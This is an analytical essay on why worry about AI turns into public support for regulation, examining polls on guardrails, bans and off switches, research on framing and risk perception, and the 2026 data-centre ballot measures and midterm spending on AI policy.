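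## Why does worry about AI turn into support for control and regulation?

A parent who wants an age limit on chatbots and a researcher who wants outside tests of the largest models both support regulation, though they want different rules. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12% want less.

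The retelling experiments suggest that remedies fade as an argument passes from person to person, while the danger tends to survive, so the demand for control and regulation needs explaining. People may infer a remedy from the danger, borrow one from an industry they already know, or choose one from a pollster's list, and there is some evidence for each. Worry also raises the demand, but many people who feel hopeful about AI want rules too.

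### How a problem suggests its remedy

A frame can make one remedy seem obvious by how it presents a problem and its cause, as Entman explained in *Framing* (1993). In his example, American reporters during the Cold War presented a civil war as the problem, communist rebels as its cause and the rebels' aggression as immoral, which made American support for the other side seem like the natural answer.

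A typical version of the control-and-regulation frame is that AI may do great harm and that the companies are to blame because they build systems faster than they can test them. People who accept this will probably want someone outside the companies to restrain them. But the remedy people want depends on what they think causes the danger, as well as how dangerous they think AI is. People who blame criminals for misusing AI may want more policing, and those who fear China may want America to build faster. A warning that names no cause, such as the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, gives people little reason to prefer regulation to these other responses.

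Entman accepted that people can think of a remedy that a text leaves out, but he doubted that they often do, because most are not well informed about political issues. If he is right, many people who hear a warning that offers no remedy will react like Ron Theusch, the truck driver who feared AI but thought he could do nothing to control it.

Frames also leave out remedies. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American news presented the choice after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as war soon or sanctions probably followed by war. Entman argued that negotiation got so little publicity that few people supported it, so politicians felt no pressure to consider it. Several AI polls similarly offer only a ban, mandatory rules or no rules, so they can't show how many Americans would rather let people injured by AI sue, as Senator Hawley proposed in 2023.

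### Dread and strict rules

Psychologists began studying the link between fear and regulation in the 1970s. They asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as whether exposure was voluntary and whether anyone could control the risk, and to say how strictly each hazard should be regulated. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) grouped most of these qualities under "dread" and "unknown". Dread is the quality that set nuclear power apart from food additives in the retelling experiments, while unknown hazards are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it, and unfamiliarity mattered less. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on almost every quality. When researchers repeated the original ratings nearly 40 years later, the ranking of hazards had hardly changed.

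An AI system that escaped human control would be both dreaded and unfamiliar, while a chatbot that drafts emails would be neither, because people choose to use it and can see what it does. The theory therefore predicts strong demand for rules on some uses of AI and weak demand for rules on others, unless people treat all AI as one hazard.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used the survey company Dynata to question 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly that it requires regulation. So did people who knew more about AI and those with more education, which counts against the idea that demand for regulation comes from misunderstanding.

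These comparisons can't show that worry causes the demand for regulation, since something else could cause both. Two earlier experiments give better evidence because they assigned texts at random. The Oxford dissertation found that warnings raised support for a new agency. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, however, support for stricter rules moved only about a fifth as far as people's beliefs about AI and the environment did.

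Public demand for regulation is also high to begin with. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reported that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% thought it had done about the right amount and 8% too much. Among those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country, 83% said "too little", compared with 57% of those who expected good and bad in equal measure and 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. The last figure is rough because it comes from only about 90 people, but Navigator also found that 57% of people who love AI want more regulation of it.

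Political loyalty may matter as well. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, reanalysed a survey of 1,506 people that the German government's press office had commissioned in June 2023. They used a Bayesian network, which maps how the answer to one question helps to predict the answers to others. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's planned AI rules were adequate, and on how they intended to vote. The first result may be partly circular, since anyone who wants strict rules is likely to find the planned ones too weak. On the second, Lundgren and Tallberg found instead that ideology had no effect on support for regulation. They measured left–right views in seven countries rather than voting intentions in one, so both findings could be right.

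### Borrowing from medicines and nuclear power

Few people have a view on how to audit a language model, but most know that a new medicine needs approval before anyone can sell it. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, used this comparison when it surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and about as many wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release.

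The comparison with drug review may describe what people already want rather than persuade them to want it. The AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit, tested it in a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording, shows that 68% preferred a formal review to light-touch oversight when the question mentioned how new drugs are reviewed. On another question, which didn't mention drugs, 65% said companies should have to submit their models for government review. The 3-point difference is within the poll's 4.2-point margin of error, so the poll doesn't clearly show that the comparison helped.

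Nuclear power is a less popular model for AI regulation. In the same poll, 55% supported working with other countries on safety standards "similar to international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety", and 26% opposed it. But the question also included a warning that China might keep developing AI without restrictions, which could explain the lower support better than the comparison does. Lundgren and Tallberg see a different resemblance between AI and nuclear energy, where opinions about regulation have responded strongly to perceived risk and prominent events.

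Drug and nuclear regulation both involve more than safety testing. A drug regulator requires evidence about a product and forbids anyone to sell it without permission. Nuclear rules go further by restricting who may hold the materials at all. Someone who only wants AI companies to test their products may therefore endorse a licensing system without having considered who would get a licence.

### Distrust of companies that regulate themselves

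Voters who support regulation often mention the companies' motives when they explain why. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia, including 61% of Republicans, wanted the government to do more to regulate AI rather than leave it to the companies. Alvanetta Alexander, a Democrat who works as an informatics nurse, said that companies asked to regulate themselves usually "regulate toward their own interest". Julie Durham, a Republican who jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend, was afraid of where the information it had about her might go, and wanted both the government and the companies to be accountable.

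Distrust of companies over AI is widespread. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, found that 12% of likely voters trusted AI companies to give safety enough priority and 70% distrusted them. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

Yet in the seven-country survey, people who trusted technology firms were about as likely to want regulation as people who didn't. If distrust were a major cause of support for regulation, the two groups should differ. Perhaps distrust affects whom people want in charge more than whether they want rules.

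Labow reported that 39% of Americans trusted neither political party to handle AI well. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts outside government and the industry. A third chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, and 21% chose AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's respondents also put international scientific organisations first, just ahead of national agencies.

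### Between a ban and no rules

Regulation is often the moderate choice in these polls. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to compare three policies two at a time. The first was no regulation, with users alone responsible for illegal activity. The second was a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research shows they would be safe. The third was "guardrails", meaning mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models. Voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, guardrails to a ban by 66% to 21%, and a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

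These results give a consistent order, with guardrails beating both alternatives. With three options, majorities can instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no option beats both of the others. Entman mentions this problem as one reason not to assume that the policy with the highest approval is the most democratic choice. Voters who chose guardrails may still disagree about what the measures should contain.

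Support for a ban over no regulation has grown. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that when the institute asked 1,228 Americans to choose between the two in January 2025, 48% chose a ban and 18% chose no regulation. By June 2026, support for a ban had risen 15 points, while support for no regulation had barely changed. The rise came mainly from a fall in the share who were unsure, from about a third to a fifth, and it happened before the AI break-ins of July 2026. The earlier sample was described as Americans and the later one as likely voters, so the difference in samples could explain part of the change.

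The share who preferred the ban rose from 47% in 2025 to 73% in 2026 among Democrats, but only from 48% to 56% among Republicans. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the June poll, calls partisan differences "negligible" and puts the widest gap in the study at 11 points, on export controls, but its own results show a 17-point gap in the preference for a ban.

Support for banning new data centres also depended heavily on the alternative. When voters had to choose between banning them in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the other option included guardrails, only 38% did, although the description of the ban was the same. Some of the 57% evidently chose the ban only because the poll gave them no other way to ask for rules. The guardrails also included help for workers, so some voters may have wanted that more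 than AI safety.

### Who asked, and how the wording steers answers

Rewording a choice can reverse which option most people pick. Entman describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when the same programme was described as letting 400 die. No AI poll here compares wordings as directly, but the polls differ in important ways.

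| Poll | Who was behind it | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Non-profit that favours caution | Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same | Support or oppose federal national-security testing, with an argument on each side | 59% to 23% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Campaigner for AI regulation | Support for slow, heavily regulated development | 73% |
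| Verasight, June 2026 | Polling company, at its own expense | Support or oppose independent review before release | 89% to 11% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | University research centre | Has the government done too little or too much? | 65% to 8% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Progressive polling project | More or less regulation | 66% to 12% |

The AI Policy Institute, which TIME describes as advocating "a more cautious path" in AI development, designed and ran its own polls, including the January 2025 poll for Transformer. It recruited voters from online panels that people choose to join. In 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results were similar, so the sample is less of a concern than the wording.

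Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions in the June poll. It was highest, at 78%, when respondents chose between guardrails and no regulation. The institute says its central questions presented regulation alongside the counterargument, but this one mentioned no drawback to regulation. It described guardrails as preventing bioweapons and escape from human control, while the other side offered only freedom from rules. Earlier questions had already mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Support was lowest, at 59%, on a question that included the objection that testing could give the government too much influence over companies and slow American development.

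The proposals also differed in who would run the tests. While 59% supported letting government experts test the models, 71% supported a bill requiring companies to run their own tests before release. The gap was widest among Democrats, 56% of whom supported the first proposal and 72% the second, compared with 65% and 72% of Republicans. Since 94% of Democrats in the sample disapproved of President Trump, some may have wanted the tests but not wanted his administration to run them.

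Polls can show higher support for AI safety measures when they don't offer a "not sure" option. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), which didn't offer one, found 89% in favour of independent review before release and 11% against. In the AI Policy Institute's question on company testing, 71% were in favour and 16% were unsure. Leaving out the unsure respondents raises support to about 85%, close to Verasight's figure.

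Some supportive answers are also hard to combine into one policy. In response to the Future of Life Institute's questions, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% supported both, because the two figures add up to 137%. Those people may want a pause first and slow development afterwards, or they may have agreed with anything that sounded cautious.

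The sponsors' interests don't explain the majority, however. Annenberg has no evident stake in the result and used a short question that let people say the government was already doing the right amount, yet 65% wanted more. An independent CBS News and YouGov poll in September 2026 also found that more people thought the government should restrict AI than promote it. Wording affects how strict the rules appear to be more than it affects the size of the majority.

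The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) uses a questionnaire that takes about 20 minutes and gives people background information and arguments for and against each AI policy. The answers show what people might think after some study, which can differ from what they think now.

### Two meanings of control

"Control" can mean that people are able to stop or change an AI system that misbehaves. It can also mean deciding who may build AI systems. Either is possible without the other. A government could license only three companies, whose systems nobody can reliably shut down. Engineers could also invent a dependable way to shut systems down and let anyone use it, with no limit on who may build them.

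In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Support for limits on developers varied much more.

| What voters supported | Share | What would be controlled |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch | 86% | Machines |
| Action by Congress on the risk of losing control | 84% | Machines, by unspecified means |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | 82% | Machines and developers |
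| Required rather than voluntary government review | 65% | Developers |
| A temporary ban rather than guardrails | 21% | Developers |

The first three items were statements to agree or disagree with, a format that tends to produce agreement. The second combined two claims, that "there is a serious risk of losing control" and that Congress should address it, so someone who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to pay attention had no suitable answer. The last two items made people choose between policies, so the difference in format accounts for some of the fall from 86% to 21%.

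The third and fifth questions both involve holding back development until someone shows it is safe. If everyone answered both, at least 48% of voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it, yet chose guardrails over a ban. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because the guardrails were supposed to stop AI from evading human control, while the ban covered any system more powerful than today's, even one far less capable than a person. These voters seem to want AI that people can control, and to prefer getting it without stopping development.

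The 86% can easily be cited as support for policies that respondents may not have had in mind. According to the institute, researchers discuss three ways to provide an off switch. Operators can cut the power or network connection, companies can restrict a model or withdraw access to it, and governments can control access to the specialised chips needed to build and run it, for example through licences. The institute acknowledges that the question didn't specify any of these, so a politician could cite the answer of a voter who pictured a switch on a wall as support for licensing who may buy chips.

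People who want a guarantee that AI systems can be switched off have a reasonable argument for accepting some authority over developers, because someone has to require the off switch and check that it works. But that authority could apply the same safety rule to everyone, so a further argument is needed to show that only a few companies should be allowed to build the systems.

"Loss of control" is similarly ambiguous in the German survey, where one category covered fears of losing control, autonomy or freedom because of AI. People who fear losing their freedom may be as wary of a powerful regulator as they are of powerful AI.

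Lundgren and Tallberg measured preferences about the goal of regulation separately from preferences about who holds power. In their conjoint experiment, people chose between proposals whose features varied randomly. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that favoured safety than those that favoured innovation. Putting governments rather than companies in charge made a difference of only about 3 points.

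A 12-point lead means that people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. If the researchers drew each proposal's features independently, the two proposals matched on this feature in half the pairs, so it could not affect those choices. In the other half, people would have chosen safety about 62% of the time. This preference is clear, but smaller than that of voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute, who preferred a focus on safety review to a focus on AI opportunity by 69% to 19%.

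Preferences about who should be in charge also varied by country. People in China, Germany, the UK and the United States favoured governments. Brazilians slightly favoured self-regulation by technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. The preference for safety as a goal was more widely shared, although it was not statistically significant in China.

Many Americans are unsure who should have the last word on AI safety. In a Verasight poll, 80% said they would let the federal government block an AI system found to pose a risk. But when asked who should generally decide when the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the company and 35% were unsure.

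Many people also suspect that firms could exploit the rules. In the same survey, 43% thought the regulations proposed by AI companies were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. The first answer described firms shaping the rules to favour established players, so respondents did not have to think of that danger themselves, but a large share still recognised the sixth part of the careful argument. Public support for independent review was also overwhelming, so people can want regulation without wanting the rules that the largest firms propose.

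### Racing, stopping and open access

The case for control and regulation competes with other ways of presenting AI, including as a race between countries, but the race argument loses in its simplest form. In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. However, the poll described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who feared China could have chosen it for that reason.

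Competing with China is more popular when it doesn't require rushing AI development. In a June 2026 poll, 71% of respondents gave priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining America's strategic advantage, while 17% gave priority to developers' freedom to innovate. CBS News found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China, but would rather slow development than stop it. These aims conflict unless China slows down too. A poll that asks about each aim separately doesn't show which one people would give up.

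An international agreement could resolve the conflict, but the US parties disagree about working with other countries. Fox News (2026) found in May that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in China favoured national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. People in the two countries that would matter most to an agreement were thus less enthusiastic about one than people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa or the UK.

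A permanent, complete stop to AI has little support, although polls can make it look popular. CBS News found that very few Americans wanted one. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That figure combines people who would allow it under those conditions with people who never would. The institute reported the two groups separately for expert-level AI, where 40% wanted at least a halt until it is proven safe and 17% wanted it never to be built.

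Supporters of open access want developers to release powerful models for anyone to use and modify. They argue that this encourages innovation and weakens the largest companies' monopoly power. Critics reply that nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. The 2024 poll suggested voters were sceptical of open access, but TIME reported this cautiously and gave no figure. The closest option to open access in the June 2026 poll was to hold users responsible and leave developers unregulated, which 8% preferred to guardrails. This is an imperfect measure of support for open access, because someone can support open models and still want rules for the companies that release them.

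A YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute found that 74% of Americans were concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies, a worry that also motivates support for open access. Respondents to the institute's own survey rated concentration of power among the strongest reasons not to develop advanced AI. Neither result shows whether people would rather spread the technology more widely or regulate the companies that have it. A better question would offer both remedies and explain that open models are harder to recall.

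### Does talk of danger strengthen the race?

Warnings about AI may also work against regulation by encouraging a race between countries, as Nature's 2023 editorial argued. A system that could defeat humanity could presumably also win a war, so a government that believes the warning has a reason to build the system before its rivals do. If the government also believes that rules will slow its own companies, greater fear of AI could lead it to regulate less.

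The argument depends on whether leaders fear the AI system or a rival country more. They have much to gain from building the system first if they think the first country to build it will be able to control it, but nothing to gain if they expect it to be uncontrollable and kill everyone. A shortened warning could easily leave out how hard the system may be to control, and a warning that mentions its power without that difficulty is more likely to encourage a race than the full argument is.

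In the United States, concern about foreign rivals has been used to argue both for caution in regulating AI and for more government oversight. TIME reported in 2024 that technology executives and lobbyists repeatedly cited competition with China as a reason to be careful with regulation. By June 2026, however, some White House officials were considering a formal safety review of advanced models before release. Officials were worried about national security, according to the AI Policy Institute's questions, and one reason for examining American systems was the fear that foreign enemies would misuse them.

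Support for rules has stayed high while worry has grown, so the polls give little sign that warnings have turned the public against regulation. But the polls only measure these attitudes together and do not show the effect of a particular warning. Researchers could test the argument by having some people read that AI may become extremely powerful and others read that nobody may be able to control it, then asking both groups to choose between safety rules and a faster national programme.

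Some policies appeal to supporters of both frames. In the June poll, 64% of respondents and 72% of Republicans supported export controls on AI software and hardware. A politician could present these controls as keeping a dangerous technology under control, but they restrict who gets American AI without requiring American companies to test anything.

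## Does public support decide which AI rules are passed?

Majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want safety tests, export controls and an off switch for AI, but politicians can go years without enacting a popular policy and not lose an election over it. Research on other issues suggests that public opinion matters most when many voters care strongly, and until 2026 few seemed to care that much about AI. Politicians then responded quickly to opposition to data centres, but the resulting rules were about land and electricity, not the behaviour of AI systems.

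### Why popular policies stall

Polls count everyone equally, however much they care about an issue, but politicians have to guess who will vote, donate or campaign because of it. In Navigator's polling, 66% want more AI regulation and 12% want less. Suppose 1 in 100 of those who want more would change their vote over it, compared with 1 in 10 of those who want less. A candidate who backs regulation would then gain 0.66 percentage points and lose 1.2, despite agreeing with most voters. If AI became important enough to change the votes of 1 in 20 supporters, the gain would rise to 3.3 points and outweigh the loss.

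A bill in the US Congress has to pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 of 100 votes. This makes it much easier to stop or weaken a law than to pass one, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied who benefits when few voters follow an issue. He compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. These rules help determine who controls a country's largest firms, but they get little public attention. Culpepper found that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. They had the money to lobby for years on a dull subject, and politicians and journalists deferred to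 their expertise.

High salience weakens both advantages. Culpepper's contrasting case is executive pay, which angers many voters. When such an issue is in the news, a politician can gain votes by opposing business and lose them by deferring to it. Companies may still win, but they have to make their case in public.

If Culpepper is right, AI companies should have most influence over details that voters never hear about, such as how developers must test a model and what they must report. But the managers he studied mostly wanted the same thing, while AI companies disagree enough to fund opposing campaigns.

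### What 1,779 policy questions showed

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested the public's influence more broadly in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They then compared the influence of people on middle incomes, people near the top tenth of incomes, and major interest groups.

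Gilens and Page found that policies average Americans liked were more likely to pass, but this relationship almost vanished once they accounted for the preferences of affluent Americans and interest groups. The government adopted about 45% of the changes that four in five affluent Americans favoured, compared with about 18% of those that only one in five favoured. On this evidence, average citizens mostly get what they want when richer people or organised groups want it too.

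Critics doubt that the method can separate these influences, because average and affluent Americans usually agree. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of the questions. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often than the middle class, 53% of the time compared with 47%. Omar Bashir pointed out in 2015 that the statistical model explained only about 7% of the variation in which policies passed.

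Income may not divide people much on AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with more education, who also tend to earn more, were more supportive of it. So if wealth is holding back AI rules, it is probably through donors and companies rather than the opinions of affluent voters.

Gilens and Page found that even when 80% of the public supported a change, the government adopted it within four years only about 43% of the time. Popular proposals often fail in Washington, so a stalled AI bill needs no special explanation. It may also be too early to call the AI bills failures, since a proposal first polled in 2023 has until 2027 to be adopted within four years.

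At least in local government, most officials supported regulating AI, so their own opinions were not the obstacle. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys of about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. However, 52% said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Culpepper would expect officials like these to rely on whoever has the expertise.

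### Why parties avoided AI

Parties often look for issues that divide voters, yet AI barely featured in party platforms or social media posts in Europe or the United States. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason, based on a survey experiment with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI, while a control group of 3,304 read nothing.

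The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised both. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org.

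In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign one of the petitions. The table shows how the statements changed these shares.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced the potential for mobilisation, although the paper's subtitle attributes this effect to politicising AI in general. The pessimistic statement was the closest of the three to the short version of the danger argument, though it was about jobs rather than catastrophe. It made more people want politicians to act, but no more willing to sign anything.

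The statements also tended to weaken people's existing opinions. The pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic, while the optimistic one lowered it among pessimists. Battiston and colleagues conclude that populist parties have little to gain from an extreme position on AI, because voters hold moderate views. The difficulty for centrist parties is that warning people about AI did little to increase support for their usual remedies, and nobody knows which voters will gain or lose from the technology.

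Almost 43% of the full sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only around 3% did so on Change.org. The survey company allowed the link only on the last screen, so some people probably closed the page. In Social Change Lab's British trial, more than a quarter of participants signed a petition, which suggests that the effort required greatly affects how many people sign. Of those who signed on Change.org, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one, so even the most motivated participants mostly wanted to promote AI as well as protect workers from it.

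The effects on policy opinions had disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. It is also a better guide to why parties avoided AI in 2024 than to what they would do in 2026, by which time Democrats and Republicans had begun to differ more in how much they worried about AI. Even so, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in early 2026 whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than Donald Trump, and Democrats and Republicans differed least on AI regulation.

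### The vote against data centres

In April 2026, Ballotpedia expected at least five local votes on data centres that year (*Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 such measures, and the side opposed to development won 40 (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

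Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that citizens, rather than elected officials, introduced more than half of the measures. Ohio had the most. According to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), a coalition of lawyers and residents there helped more than a dozen communities draft the wording. The coalition is now collecting signatures for a statewide ban on large data centres.

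In Annenberg's February and March survey, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. In NBC News' exit poll that November, 76% of voters said they would oppose one in their community, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The rise may be smaller than these figures suggest, because 70% of the people who took a side in Annenberg's survey were already opposed, and voters differ from the adult population as a whole.

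Politicians took notice of public opinion. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but during the campaign he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who said his pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium.

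The votes will stop fewer projects than the margins suggest. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes many of the successful measures as narrow, although Mother Jones wrote that they banned data centres or halted all planned ones. Several measures apply only to facilities above a set size, such as 25 megawatts of power demand, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and WVXU expects those in Ohio with permits or under construction to go ahead largely as planned. The measures could even benefit owners of existing data centres, who, according to the National Law Review article, may be able to charge higher rents because they will face less new competition.

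Data centres were easier to organise against than AI models. Each is built in a particular place, so residents know which council to petition and which neighbours to call. Residents could also force a vote and win it with a simple majority, without needing 60 votes in the Senate. And they had a specific proposal to vote on, whereas someone who tells a pollster that AI needs more regulation may have no particular rule in mind.

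Fear of AI was only part of the reason people opposed data centres. People in Ohio told WVXU they were concerned about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials' secrecy. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres a "convenient proxy" for larger arguments about the future, including resentment of technology billionaires. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek event that people in his focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. People could have any of these objections without having heard that an AI system might escape human control.

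### Money on both sides

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy in the midterms. Public First, which supports stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million by its own count. Its backers include Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei. Leading the Future, which wants light national rules, spent at least $54 million. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The networks disagree in particular about whether a national law should displace the states' own AI laws (pre-emption).

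When NDTV Profit published its count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed had won, as had 10 of Public First's 17. These records are hard to compare because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway.

The clearest contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June, in which Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, was a candidate. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. He lost despite the greater spending on his side, though many other things can decide a primary. The result also cost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation from Brockman, who withdrew it amid protests from OpenAI employees. He had already given the group $25 million earlier in the year.

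The side that crypto and AI committees supported lost nine of the 12 competitive contests that had a result by the morning after the election, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The count can't be used to judge AI money by itself, because it combines two industries and crypto's largest committee alone spent $166 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and Public First had both largely stayed out of general election races.

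Donors who help elect a candidate can't be sure the winner will vote or govern as they want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed. But blocking a law takes far fewer political allies than passing one, so $1 million probably buys more influence for opponents of regulation than for supporters.

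### Was AI a voting issue?

Midterm polls appear to contradict each other about how much AI mattered. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC poll from October, and Mills quotes Buchanan on Cygnal's polling after the election.

| Poll | What voters answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% said AI data centres |
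| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% said AI |
| NBC News exit poll | How much data centres mattered to their vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% a "major" factor |

The low figures come from questions that allowed only one answer, while the exit poll let voters call several issues major factors. A voter whose main concern is the cost of living may also count data centres as a major factor because she blames them for her electricity bill. Reason offers this explanation, which fits the results better than the idea that one set of polls is wrong. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin also found strong opposition to data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

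The wave of Democratic victories is poor evidence that AI decided the election, because Trump and his party were unpopular for many other reasons. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, but most Republicans opposed one too and still voted Republican. The magazine *Reason* mentions an analysis posted on X in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than other Democrats. *Reason* suggests that candidates from both parties had turned against data centres, so voters could no longer tell them apart on the issue.

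Some candidates with a record on AI safety won seats in Congress, including new House members Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, both architects of state AI laws. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator re-elected in Georgia, gave a speech attacking "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own AI risks human extinction. He used the extinction warning to accuse rich executives of hypocrisy, and did not mention how the disaster might happen or how likely it is.

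### An ignored majority or a weak one?

Some people take this record as proof that officials ignore the public. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, told the Newsweek event that AI leaders ask politicians to regulate them "but don't really", and support both parties to avoid regulation. The Senate's rules also make it easier to block a law. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman reminded supporters of regulation that they would need 60 votes.

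Alternatively, most people may want AI rules, but not strongly or specifically enough to tell politicians what to do. This explanation fits the evidence better for rules on AI systems themselves. Hardly any voters named AI as their main reason for voting, and few of those who promised to sign a petition followed the link. Voters also give pollsters conflicting answers about bans, pauses and guardrails. A senator who wanted to follow the wishes of the 66% who favour more regulation would still have to decide whether they meant testing, licences or an age limit on chatbots.

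A weak majority is also easier to ignore, so lobbying and public indifference may be parts of the same explanation. When voters don't follow an issue, they offer little resistance to companies and campaigners. This helps safety groups as well as firms that want fewer rules, since both can brief a legislator on a bill that almost nobody else will read. The data centre votes suggest that public anger can overcome this advantage. A campaign group quoted by Mother Jones says the industry and its allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1 and still lost nearly everywhere.

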